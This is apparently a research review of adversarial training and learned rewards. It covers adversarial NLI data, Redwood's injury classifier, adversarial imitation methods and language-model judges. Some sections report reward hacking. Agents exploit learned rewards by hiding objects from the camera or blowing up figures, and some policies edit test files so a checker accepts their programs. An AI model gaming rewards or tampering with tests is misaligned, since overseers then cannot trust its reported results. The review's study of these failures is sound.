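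Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this idea with 20 rounds of data collection. The task was natural language inference, where a model reads a paragraph and judges whether a statement follows from it. They used a small set of paragraphs so that the writers had a realistic chance of finding most of the kinds of mistake the model could make. For comparison, they also collected ordinary examples about the same paragraphs.

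For the first four rounds, models trained on the ordinary examples did better than those trained on the adversarial ones, which agrees with the randomised study. By the end, the models trained on adversarial examples did better. On a test set prepared by experts, the model trained on all 20 rounds of adversarial examples reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples also used more varied words and sentence structures and contained fewer artifacts.

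These results support the view that poor coverage caused much of the trouble in single-round collection, but they don't show that many rounds help a model learn the task in general. The adversarial examples gave no advantage on MNLI, a large benchmark for the same task, or on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on superficial overlap between two sentences. Covering a few paragraphs thoroughly may not help a model much with unfamiliar ones. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

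### Redwood Research's injury classifier

For some uses, avoiding a rare but serious failure matters more than average accuracy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this problem with a deliberately simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier must block any continuation in which a character suffers a new physical injury. Safe continuations are the positives, and a continuation with an injury that gets past the classifier is an adversarial negative.

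Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), began with 166,210 labelled extracts from fan fiction, about 10% of which described someone being injured. They then added three kinds of adversarial example: 1,492 that contractors wrote unaided, 12,514 that a language model produced by paraphrasing those, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a software tool that suggested changes. Each time they added examples, they removed the same number of ordinary extracts, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

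| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test set, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe extracts blocked in the same test set | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but the classifier missed as many injuries in random text as before. There were only two misses to start with, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The miss rate was already low because of a very strict threshold, which blocked any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. Such a strict threshold was workable because the language model could generate another continuation when one was blocked, and raters judged the filtered stories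 almost as good as unfiltered ones.

Some of the robustness carried over between attacks. After the classifier trained on the unaided examples and their paraphrases, people took longer to find failures with the tool, even though the classifier had not yet trained on any tool-assisted examples. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its remaining faults seem to be old ones rather than side effects of the extra training.

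But all these attacks came from a similar group of contractors, whose examples tended to be borderline. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using the same tool but different strategies, they found more blatant failures. Doubling the time needed to find a failure is also a modest gain if the aim is to rule out failures.

The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes of searching, they had found another blatant failure, a continuation that the classifier rated as having a 0.10% chance of being injurious. They also found that the classifier had barely learned the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out for validation, although most of them described injuries. The researchers did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails,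 because a larger model and better training choices might have produced a different result.

They suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs of the attacks. This is plausible because contractors labelled 62% of the tool-assisted training examples as injurious, compared with 10% of the ordinary extracts. A classifier could therefore improve its predictions by rating any text with signs of the tool as more likely to be injurious, without getting better at recognising injuries. At such a strict threshold, a small increase in that rating would be enough to block an example. Correct labels don't remove this shortcut, because the way an example was made still predicts its label.

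The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors had repeated the same simple tactics. They proposed updating it frequently, a remedy similar to the one Wallace and colleagues tested. Examples with obvious signs of an attack would then soon stop working, and contractors would have to write ones that looked like ordinary text. The researchers would also have rewarded contractors for finding serious failures instead of borderline ones.

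Borderline examples also create doubts about the labels. Contractors submitted an example only if they believed it was injurious, yet the labellers called just 46% of the unaided ones injurious. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang et al., 2022) found that an automatic method for selecting difficult test examples picked too many on which human annotators disagreed. Searching for a model's mistakes will also turn up cases where the correct answer is unclear, and training on those may teach the model one annotator's opinion.

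### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers can still rely on traces of where examples came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. But the drop also appeared on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Collecting hard examples separately and adding them to ordinary data could easily create the same shortcut.

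The best recent evidence in favour of adversarial examples comes from examples written by a model. *PeerReveal* (2026) trains a detector to recognise peer reviews written or rewritten by AI. Its score, averaged over three classes, was 71.0% before the final stage of training. Adding reviews from an ordinary language model raised it to 72.4%, while adding the same number from a version of that model trained as an adversary raised it to 81.2%, so the extra data alone explains very little of the gain. Unlike most reward models, though, this detector is meant to learn where text came from, so traces of how a review was made are part of the intended concept.

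The quality of the adversarial examples matters too. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) trained language models to resist harmful requests and compared two selections from the same pool of generated prompts. Training on 16 realistic, effective prompts for each kind of harm gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Even a single prompt from the better selection gave 46%. These results are compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that successful adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial tests but hurt it elsewhere.

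*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) had people disturb a task while an operator demonstrated it by controlling a robot remotely. Models trained on these recordings coped better with ambiguous instructions, disturbances and unfamiliar arrangements of objects than models trained on larger ordinary datasets. The recordings are hard positives because they show how to do the task correctly under difficult conditions, so the gain isn't evidence that negative examples help.

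Researchers are also trying to automate the search for varied mistakes. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a system for natural language inference that groups a model's failures into types and learns which types are most useful for retraining. This addresses the narrow coverage that Kaushik and colleagues observed, but none of these newer studies repeats their test, which used randomly assigned writers and a dozen unrelated datasets. It is therefore still unclear whether many rounds of human-written examples would improve performance on unfamiliar data, and the lack of any gain on MNLI and HANS after 20 rounds is a reason to doubt it.

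## Rewards learned from an agent's own behaviour in games and robotics

Several methods use an agent's own attempts at a task as negative examples for a reward model. An agent practising in a simulator produces new attempts at almost no cost, whereas people write adversarial examples slowly and expect to be paid.

### Adversarial imitation

Suppose we have recordings of an expert doing a task but no reward. An agent could learn to copy the expert's action in each situation, but its small mistakes would lead it into situations the expert never met, where it would make larger ones. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, that applies the idea of a GAN to behaviour. The agent plays the part of the generator. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training as a loop:

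1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happened.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the agent's situations and actions from the expert's.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

If D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that the expert took action a in state s, a common choice of reward is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)).

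An action earns 0.11 if D is 0.1, 0.69 if D is 0.5 and 2.30 if D is 0.9.

The labels are source labels, including in the version that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an extension in which one policy can learn several styles, such as aggressive and cautious driving, but its discriminator also uses source labels.

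Ho and Ermon prove that, in an idealised version of the problem, the agent ends up visiting the same states and taking the same actions as often as the expert does. They avoid such an exact match in practice because a finite set of recordings misses most of what an expert might do, and an agent that matched the recordings exactly could never do the rest. GAIL therefore penalises differences from the recordings more smoothly.

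Once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere, as in a GAN, so it is useless for training another agent.

### A reward that can be reused

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that something useful would remain. Their method, AIRL, writes it as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

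where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. We know π, just as the designer knows the noise density in noise-contrastive estimation, so f still carries information when D is 0.5. If the expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the agent has learned to do the same, then f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right.

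This version of f records which action the expert prefers, which isn't the same as what the expert wants. Suppose that going left from some square used to bring the agent closer to a goal, so the learned reward pays one point for it. If we now build a wall there, the agent can push left against the wall forever and collect a point each time. To prevent this, AIRL splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

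Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on future rewards, g is the reward for being in a state, and h measures how promising a state is. Knowledge about routes can go into h, which we discard after training. The optimal g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a further technical condition holds.

Fu and colleagues report that AIRL recovered the true reward in small artificial tasks. It imitated about as well as GAIL in the original environments and did far better when the environment changed. Training against an agent can therefore produce a reusable reward, at least when the discriminator has the right structure. But that structure only separates the goal from the routes to it, so if every state the expert seeks out also has some irrelevant feature, g can reward that feature instead.

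### Retraining a success classifier on the agent's states

It's often easier to show a robot what success looks like than to demonstrate the whole task. The obvious method is to train a classifier once, with pictures of success as positives and states reached by random actions as negatives, and use its output as the reward. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warn that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier. Their method, VICE, uses an AIRL-style discriminator and keeps training the classifier with the current agent's states as negatives.

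They compared the two methods on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a spot three metres away, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The last column is for an agent that received a point whenever it was actually in the goal region. All figures are final distances to the goal, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
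|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant made almost no progress. In a second version of the experiment, where the ant only had to reach the goal once, it finished 3.93 metres from the goal, farther away than it had started.

Distance to the goal is a good measure because VICE never used it in training. But it measures the agent's performance, not the classifier's accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether an agent found false successes or got no useful guidance. The last column suggests that guidance matters a great deal. On two tasks VICE did better than the true signal, and a more accurate definition of success can't be the reason. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward giving credit for partial progress. The results are therefore strong evidence that fresh negatives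 improve the training signal, but weaker evidence that they help the classifier learn a better concept.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) introduced VICE-RAQ, a later version of VICE in which a person also answers queries about some of the states the robot reaches. Unlike VICE's own negatives, these answers are quality labels.

### Cues the agent can't copy

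Early in training, a discriminator can recognise the agent by how badly it performs the task. As the agent improves, that difference shrinks and the discriminator has to find others. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that this can fail badly, using simulated robot arms, 100 human demonstrations per task and a discriminator that saw camera images.

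In one task the arm had to lift a red cube. GAIL could learn this with some help, described below. Żołna and colleagues then added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, and GAIL failed. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. It treated any other starting position as a sign that the agent was acting, so the reward no longer depended much on what the arm did.

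To check this explanation, they started the agent's training episodes from the positions in the demonstrations, and GAIL did much better. As in the two-feature example, the agent needed to produce failures that had the cue, but it couldn't do so before this change because it doesn't choose where the blocks start. Once its failures had the experts' starting positions, those positions were no longer a reliable cue. The generator in an image GAN doesn't have this limitation, because it controls every pixel the discriminator sees.

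The GAIL discriminator also failed to recognise new expert demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, which means it classified them as the agent's behaviour.

TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each episode to stop the discriminator from relying on cues unrelated to the task. Neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet, so any difference between their frames must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator correctly classifies at least half of these frames, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, which makes it unlearn the cue. Weakening the discriminator wouldn't work as well, because it needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the arm has lifted one.

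The table gives the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. "Distortion" means randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images. Both methods also stopped episodes early, for a reason given in the next part.

| Method | Red cube only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL, no distortion | 115 | 5 |
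| TRAIL, no distortion | 165 | 10 |

TRAIL helped a great deal with the extra blocks, but only when combined with distortion. It also still worked when the robot's gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, which again hurt GAIL. To use the method, the designer must know of some data that contain no task behaviour, and it probably wouldn't remove a cue that appears only later in an episode.

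Żołna and colleagues also tested the extreme case, a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, which is what a discriminator would give if an irrelevant cue perfectly separated the two. On the simple lifting task, agents still earned about half as much reward as with TRAIL, probably because the demonstrations were in the memory they learned from. With the extra blocks, they learned nothing. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a different risk, that the agent will match the irrelevant features and settle into behaviour that may not be meaningful.

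### Successes labelled as failures

The discriminator comes to use the irrelevant cues partly because the agent's successes are false negatives, which it can reject only by using something other than success. Żołna and colleagues reduced the problem by ending an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed high for ten steps, so that few successful frames entered the data. Ending episodes according to the true reward worked even better, which supports the explanation, although that reward wouldn't be available in a real application.

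Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the labels' meaning instead. They treat the expert's behaviour as successful and the agent's as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Write L₁ for the average of −log D, the loss for examples that should count as successes, and L₀ for the average of −log(1 − D), the loss for examples that should count as failures. If a share η of the agent's behaviour is successful, then

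L₀(agent) = η · L₀(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures).

We can't compute the terms on the right, because nobody has labelled the agent's attempts. But if the agent's successes look like the expert's, we can use the expert's recordings for the first term and rearrange:

(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert).

Suppose half of the agent's attempts succeed, and D is 0.9 for every success and 0.1 for every failure. L₀(agent) is then 1.20, mostly a penalty for scoring the successes highly. Subtracting 0.5 × L₀(expert) = 1.15 leaves 0.05, which is the failures' contribution, so the discriminator is no longer penalised for scoring the agent's successes highly.

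The full loss is

η · L₁(expert) + max(−β, L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert)),

where β is zero or a small positive number. The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network could push the estimate far below zero by overfitting, and the maximum prevents that.

Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated walker and on lifting and stacking with a robot arm. GAIL and the new method both did well on the walker. On lifting, the new method learned faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. On stacking, it fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin. Throughout training on the lifting task, both methods' discriminators correctly rejected a fixed set of failures. But GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out expert demonstrations, while the new one kept accepting all of them. This is some of the best evidence in robotics about the discriminator itself, because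 Xu and Denil checked for both wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes, using examples the discriminator hadn't trained on.

One of the method's two weak points is that someone has to choose η. On the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and a high value made it classify everything as a success. Xu and Denil found that 0.5 worked best and kept it fixed, although the true share of successful attempts rises as the agent improves. If nine in ten attempts in the example succeeded and η stayed at 0.5, the difference would be 0.93 instead of about 0.01, and nearly all of it would be a penalty for recognising successes. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same loss to recorded data and also used 0.5 throughout.

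The method also assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's. The subtraction does little to protect an agent that finds a new way to succeed. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss only encourages the discriminator to accept some share of the agent's behaviour, and that the network's inductive biases determine which part.

They also studied an ordinary reward model, trained on states labelled with their true reward, and agents exploited it in every task. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object but still got a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. The stacking arm hid all the objects from the camera.

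To stop this, Xu and Denil added a discriminator that sets the reward to zero in states unlike the labelled ones. When they trained it with all the agent's states as negatives, it suppressed too much reward, and the agent improved at stacking at first, then got worse. When they treated the agent's states as unlabelled, the agents did about as well on lifting as with the true reward, and stacking performance also reached its best level. The discriminator learns only where the reward model has enough data to be trusted, not what stacking is, but that was enough to stop these exploits.

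### The Humans game

None of these experiments tests whether the learner responds to the concept or to a cue that always accompanies it. A small game called Humans makes that test possible. The game comes from a series of posts on value generalisation, the problem of applying human values correctly in unfamiliar situations. In a later post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues that most AI alignment failures are failures of value generalisation.

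In the game, small figures enter from the left and have to leave on the right. The player can make the front figure drill through an obstacle or explode. An explosion clears a few blocks but kills that figure and any others nearby, and a large yellow frowning face appears. Each figure that gets out lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen.

A reward classifier was trained on recorded games to recognise the moment of a rescue. It was almost perfect on new recordings, but on altered frames it responded mostly to a bar on the screen rather than to the person leaving. When someone is blown up, a frowning face covers the bar with yellow. The classifier scored this higher than a real rescue, so an agent trained on this reward blew up everyone it could.

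The proposed fix begins by comparing the agent's highest-scoring frames with the rescues in the recordings. A second classifier learned to distinguish them almost immediately, faster than it learned to distinguish early levels of the game from later ones. This suggested that something was wrong, so the agent's frames were added to the training data as negatives and the reward classifier was retrained from scratch. An agent trained on the new reward drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy. But nobody had checked that the added frames were bad. If the agent had found a better way to rescue people, the same procedure would have trained the classifier to reject it.

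One reader reran the experiment and tested the classifiers on two kinds of altered frame. In the first kind, the bar grows but nobody is rescued, so a good classifier should give a low score. In the second, somebody is rescued but the bar doesn't move, so the score should be high.

| Change to the training data | Bar grows, no rescue | Rescue, bar doesn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's frames added as negatives | 0.578 → 0.597 | near 0 → near 0 |
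| Rescues without bar movement added as positives | 0.516 → 0.191 | near 0 → above 0 |

Adding the negatives had almost no effect on either score, whether there were only a few or 720, as in the original experiment. Adding as few as 40 of the new positives improved both scores.

The reader's explanation is that the agent's own games never contain a rescue without the bar moving, so negatives from those games can remove an exploit but can't teach the concept. That explains the second column. The first column needs a slightly different explanation, because a negative that contains the cue should count against it. In real play, the bar also never grows without a rescue. The negatives showed a frowning face on top of the bar, so the classifier could learn to reject the face while still rewarding the bar. The fall to 0.191 is more surprising, because a rule that accepts either a rescue or a growing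 bar would also fit the new positives. Perhaps the network relied less on the bar once the bar was no longer necessary for recognising every rescue.

These numbers come from a single comment about a toy game with a small classifier, and the comment gives no margin of error. The two starting scores in the first column, 0.578 and 0.516, differ by more than the negatives changed the score, so small differences mean little. The reader doesn't say how an agent trained with the new positives behaved. One rerun can't show how often negatives fail in this way, but in this case the agent's behaviour improved while its reward model kept rewarding the wrong thing. That did no harm in this game, because the agent could only make the bar grow by rescuing someone.

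## A language-model judge trained against the model it scores

Unlike the classifier in the Humans game, which started with no information about rescues, a language-model judge has already learned a good deal about what makes answers right. Source labels might therefore be enough to draw out the intended concept. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) tested this with a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The policy's only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer came from a set of reference answers. On three tasks, a program could check answers but was not used in RAL's reward, so we can see how well the judge's reward substitutes for the true one.

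### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy reads a batch of questions. It makes several attempts at each one, usually eight, writing out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. The judge reads the question and one answer, without the reasoning, and replies with a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it gives to A is the reward.
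3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above average for their question, and less likely to repeat the others.
4. The judge trains on the policy's answers, labelled B, and on the reference answers to the same questions, labelled A.

An attempt in the wrong format earns nothing, and the judge never sees it.

In the third part, the algorithm subtracts the average reward for the question from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts receive 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give the same result. The judge's probabilities can therefore be very inaccurate as long as it ranks the attempts well.

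Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the same kind of reward with a checker, and they worked out what it encourages. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities that the references and the policy give to an answer x. If the judge were always ideal, the policy's average reward would be

Σ q(x) · p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This sum is at most 0.5, and equals 0.5 only when q equals p. Training therefore pushes the policy to imitate the references, and the policy learns to be correct only because the references are correct.

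Bou and colleagues use an update gate to keep the judge and the policy in balance. If the judge's recent accuracy rises above a threshold (90% for one task, 75% for the others), the gate pauses the judge's training for at most 20 or 50 steps in a row. Without the gate, the judge might come to reject nearly everything, leaving the policy little to learn from.

The hardest experiment, on grant abstracts, adds two more safeguards. A third of the judge's training examples come from a store of the policy's past outputs and the matching references. The copy of the judge that assigns rewards moves only 0.5% of the way towards the newly trained weights at each update.

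### Three tasks with a hidden checker

In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it combines three or four numbers to reach a target and writes the expression into a small program. With 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, one solution is 54/2 + 29. The policy can cheat by editing the file that tests its program. In the third task, it reads a molecule's structure in a text notation called SMILES and works out the chemical formula. For example, "CCO" is ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O.

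The table gives scores, out of 1, on 800 test questions per task. The smaller judge is the same size as the policy, and the larger one has 4 to 19 times as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to give the reference answers high probability.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| True reward multiplied by the judge's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
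| RAL, smaller judge | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

With the larger judge, RAL matched the true reward on the first two tasks, within the margin of error, and beat it on chemical formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest that it did better on formulas because a judge can prefer some wrong answers to others. When all eight attempts at a question are wrong, the true reward is zero for each of them and the policy learns nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the judge's reward by the true reward also helped, even though the product is zero for every wrong answer. The difference may just reflect variation between training runs. The published margins are about what 800 test questions would produce on their own, so they probably leave out that variation.

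The comparison also favours RAL in two ways. RAL trained for longer than the methods that used the true reward, and each score is the best that a method reached at any point in training. Designers without a checker wouldn't know when to stop training to get that score. Using the best score matters most on Countdown-Code, where policies trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse.

Larger judges produced better policies. On Countdown-Code, a judge with 14 billion parameters brought the policy close to the level reached by training on the true reward, and one with 32 billion brought it above that level after about 4,000 steps. The larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely. The judge replies with one letter and no written reasoning, so it has to check each answer in a single pass, and a larger network can probably check more of the answer.

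### One right answer or several

Multiplication and chemical formulas are the most favourable tasks possible for source labels, because each question has one right answer and the reference always gives it. If the policy is right with probability a, the best discriminator scores the right answer 1/(1 + a) and any wrong answer 0.

| Share of policy's answers that are right | Best score for the right answer | Best score for a wrong answer | Best judge's accuracy at naming the source |
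|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0 | 52.5% |

This judge checks answers perfectly throughout, even when it can barely tell who wrote them. After adjusting for each question's average and spread, its rewards also match the true rewards exactly. In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, but its scores still went down as the policy's errors grew. A judge with near-chance accuracy can therefore still be useful while the policy makes some mistakes.

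The policy's correct answers are wrongly labeled as negatives, but this does little harm here. A correct product has the same digits as the reference, so the judge has no cue for rejecting one and accepting the other. The results show that a language model can learn a demanding concept from noisy labels when it has almost no shortcut available, but not that it would choose the concept over a shortcut.

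Countdown-Code is a better test because most puzzles have several correct expressions. Suppose the references always put the division first, as in 54/2 + 29, while a policy that is always right writes 29 + 54/2 half the time. The best possible judge gives 0.67 to the first form and 0 to the second, the same score it gives a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues think differences like this may partly explain why the real judge's accuracy stayed above chance throughout training.

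The policy improved anyway, but it could have improved even if the judge had learned "C and S" and accepted correct answers only in the familiar form. The experiments didn't test the judge on correct expressions that looked different from the references, so we can't tell whether it did.

The judge's instructions also helped it. The multiplication instructions described a reference as an "exact-product reference". The Countdown-Code instructions listed the rules of the puzzle and stated whether the policy had edited the test file. Bou and colleagues saw little cheating, but no reference ever edited the tests, so the judge could detect cheating without learning anything subtle. Only the chemistry instructions left the judge to infer from the examples that references were correct.

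### A fairer comparison with likelihood training

Fine-tuning on positives alone scored only 0.005 and 0.449, but much of the gap between it and the RAL policy could come from reasoning rather than the judge. The reference answers contain no reasoning, so fine-tuning taught the policy to answer immediately, and Bou and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off. The RAL policy could write over a thousand words of reasoning before it gave a product. On chemical formulas, where reasoning seems to matter less, fine-tuning beat every other method by at least 0.129.

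A fairer control would let the policy reason and then reward it for the probability it gives to the reference answer. Cai and colleagues included such a control when they tested RARO, their method with side-by-side comparisons and ties. They used the make-24 puzzles and DeepMath, a varied set of mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Training | Make 24 (1.5B), % correct | DeepMath (1.5B), % correct | DeepMath (7B), % correct |
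|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| Reasoning, rewarded by likelihood | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 |
| Reasoning, rewarded by the judge (RARO) | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning, true reward | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 |

For the larger model on DeepMath, the judge's advantage over likelihood shrinks from 15.2 points to 8.2 once the likelihood-trained policy can reason. On the number puzzles, rewarding likelihood barely changed the policy. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were too uninformative to guide it. The reward also favours one particular expression when many would be correct, which may have contributed.

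RARO scored almost nine points lower than training on the true reward on DeepMath with the 7B model, while RAL matched training on the true reward on its own tasks. One likely reason is that checking a DeepMath answer can be as hard as solving the problem. Another is that RARO's judge and policy are the same network, so the judge can't be larger than the policy. RARO's judge reasons before giving a verdict. Without that reasoning, it declared every pair a tie, and accuracy with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. RAL's judges worked without reasoning, but the answers they judged were mostly short and easy to compare with the question.

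After training, Cai and colleagues also used the judge to choose among answers. The 7B policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the judge picked one through a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A judge that had learned only the experts' style would be unlikely to help that much.

### When the judge learns style

RAL's judge never reads the policy's reasoning, which removes many cues about who wrote an answer. R-AIRL, a method from Fanconi and colleagues, uses a judge that does read it. The method counts a policy solution as a positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions, to test the effect of this rule.

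With the rule, the policy solved 56% of the problems instead of 31%, and the correlation between the judge's reward and correctness was 0.47 instead of 0.18. Adding expert solutions with inserted errors as negatives raised that correlation to 0.54 and lowered the correlation between the reward and the solution's format from 0.28 to 0.11, but it hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

The improvement is large, but it came from better labels. Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external checker, yet it compares final answers with the expert's, which is how a checker for GSM8K usually works. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven, but a policy trained directly on whether its answers were correct beat R-AIRL in all nine. For one 7B model on GSM8K, training on correctness gave 89.0%, R-AIRL 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning 70.1%.

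R-AIRL adds a reusable judge that can score reasoning. Using it to choose among 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests, and judges trained with one model also helped rank solutions from another. But versions that scored every token were less stable. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, and one such policy solved only 38.4% of the GSM8K problems.

Damani and colleagues accept that source labels teach the judge style, and they make use of this. The policy's reward is the judge's probability that a person wrote the answer if the answer passes a checker, and zero otherwise. The judge is trained only on those policy answers that pass, so it doesn't have to learn correctness and can learn the other ways the policy's answers differ from people's.

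The main task was to fix bugs in short programs while changing as little as possible, as human programmers usually do. A policy trained on the checker alone often rewrote the whole program. With both the checker and the judge as rewards, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. With the judge alone, the edits were small but accuracy did not improve. A bug can have many correct fixes, and an edit's size is easier to see than its correctness, so the judge apparently relied on size.

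This is the most direct evidence against relying on RAL in general, but the judge was no larger than the policy, and the policy went through the training problems only once. Damani and colleagues' judge also produced no meaningful gain in accuracy on its own on Countdown-Code, where RAL's judge did very well. Their run lasted about 117 steps, based on the batch sizes they report, whereas RAL's largest judge needed 4,000 to overtake the true reward. RAL's judge also saw only the expression and a note about the test file, while theirs had to read both files. A larger judge and longer training might therefore have rescued the bug-fixing policy, but nobody has tried.

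Story writing gave a clearer example of a shortcut. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues instead showed the judge short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style. This made training steadier, but it meant that the designers removed the length cue rather than leaving that to the adversary.

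The judge can also help when the checker is flawed. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, the checker accepted programs whose tests the policy had edited, and 10% of the demonstrations included this kind of cheating. Policies trained on the checker after fine-tuning cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding the judge cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating still increased early in training with the judge, but once it was common among the policy's outputs, the judge probably treated it as a sign that an output came from the policy.

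That protection has a limit in theory. If 10% of demonstrations cheat and 90% of the policy's answers do, an ideal judge gives cheating a score of 0.1. If only 5% of the policy's answers cheat, the score rises to 0.67, because cheating is now more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's answers. An ideal judge would therefore push the policy towards cheating 10% of the time, so the 1% in the experiment is lower than the theory predicts.

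Two related methods use a judge differently. GAD, from 2025, trains a student model using a judge that distinguishes the student's responses from a stronger teacher's. Bou and colleagues class it as distillation, where the aim is to copy the teacher, so learning its style is less of a fault. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner keeps a correctness reward, as Damani and colleagues do, but its judge scores the soundness of individual reasoning steps instead of their resemblance to demonstrations.

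### Judges that stop learning or forget

If training the judge on source labels is risky, we could use a capable judge without updating it. Bou and colleagues tried this on a task in which the policy had to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the policy's instructions didn't mention that. The fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that the real abstracts were biomedical. It compared one real abstract with one generated abstract, and the policy was rewarded whenever the judge picked the generated one as the real one.

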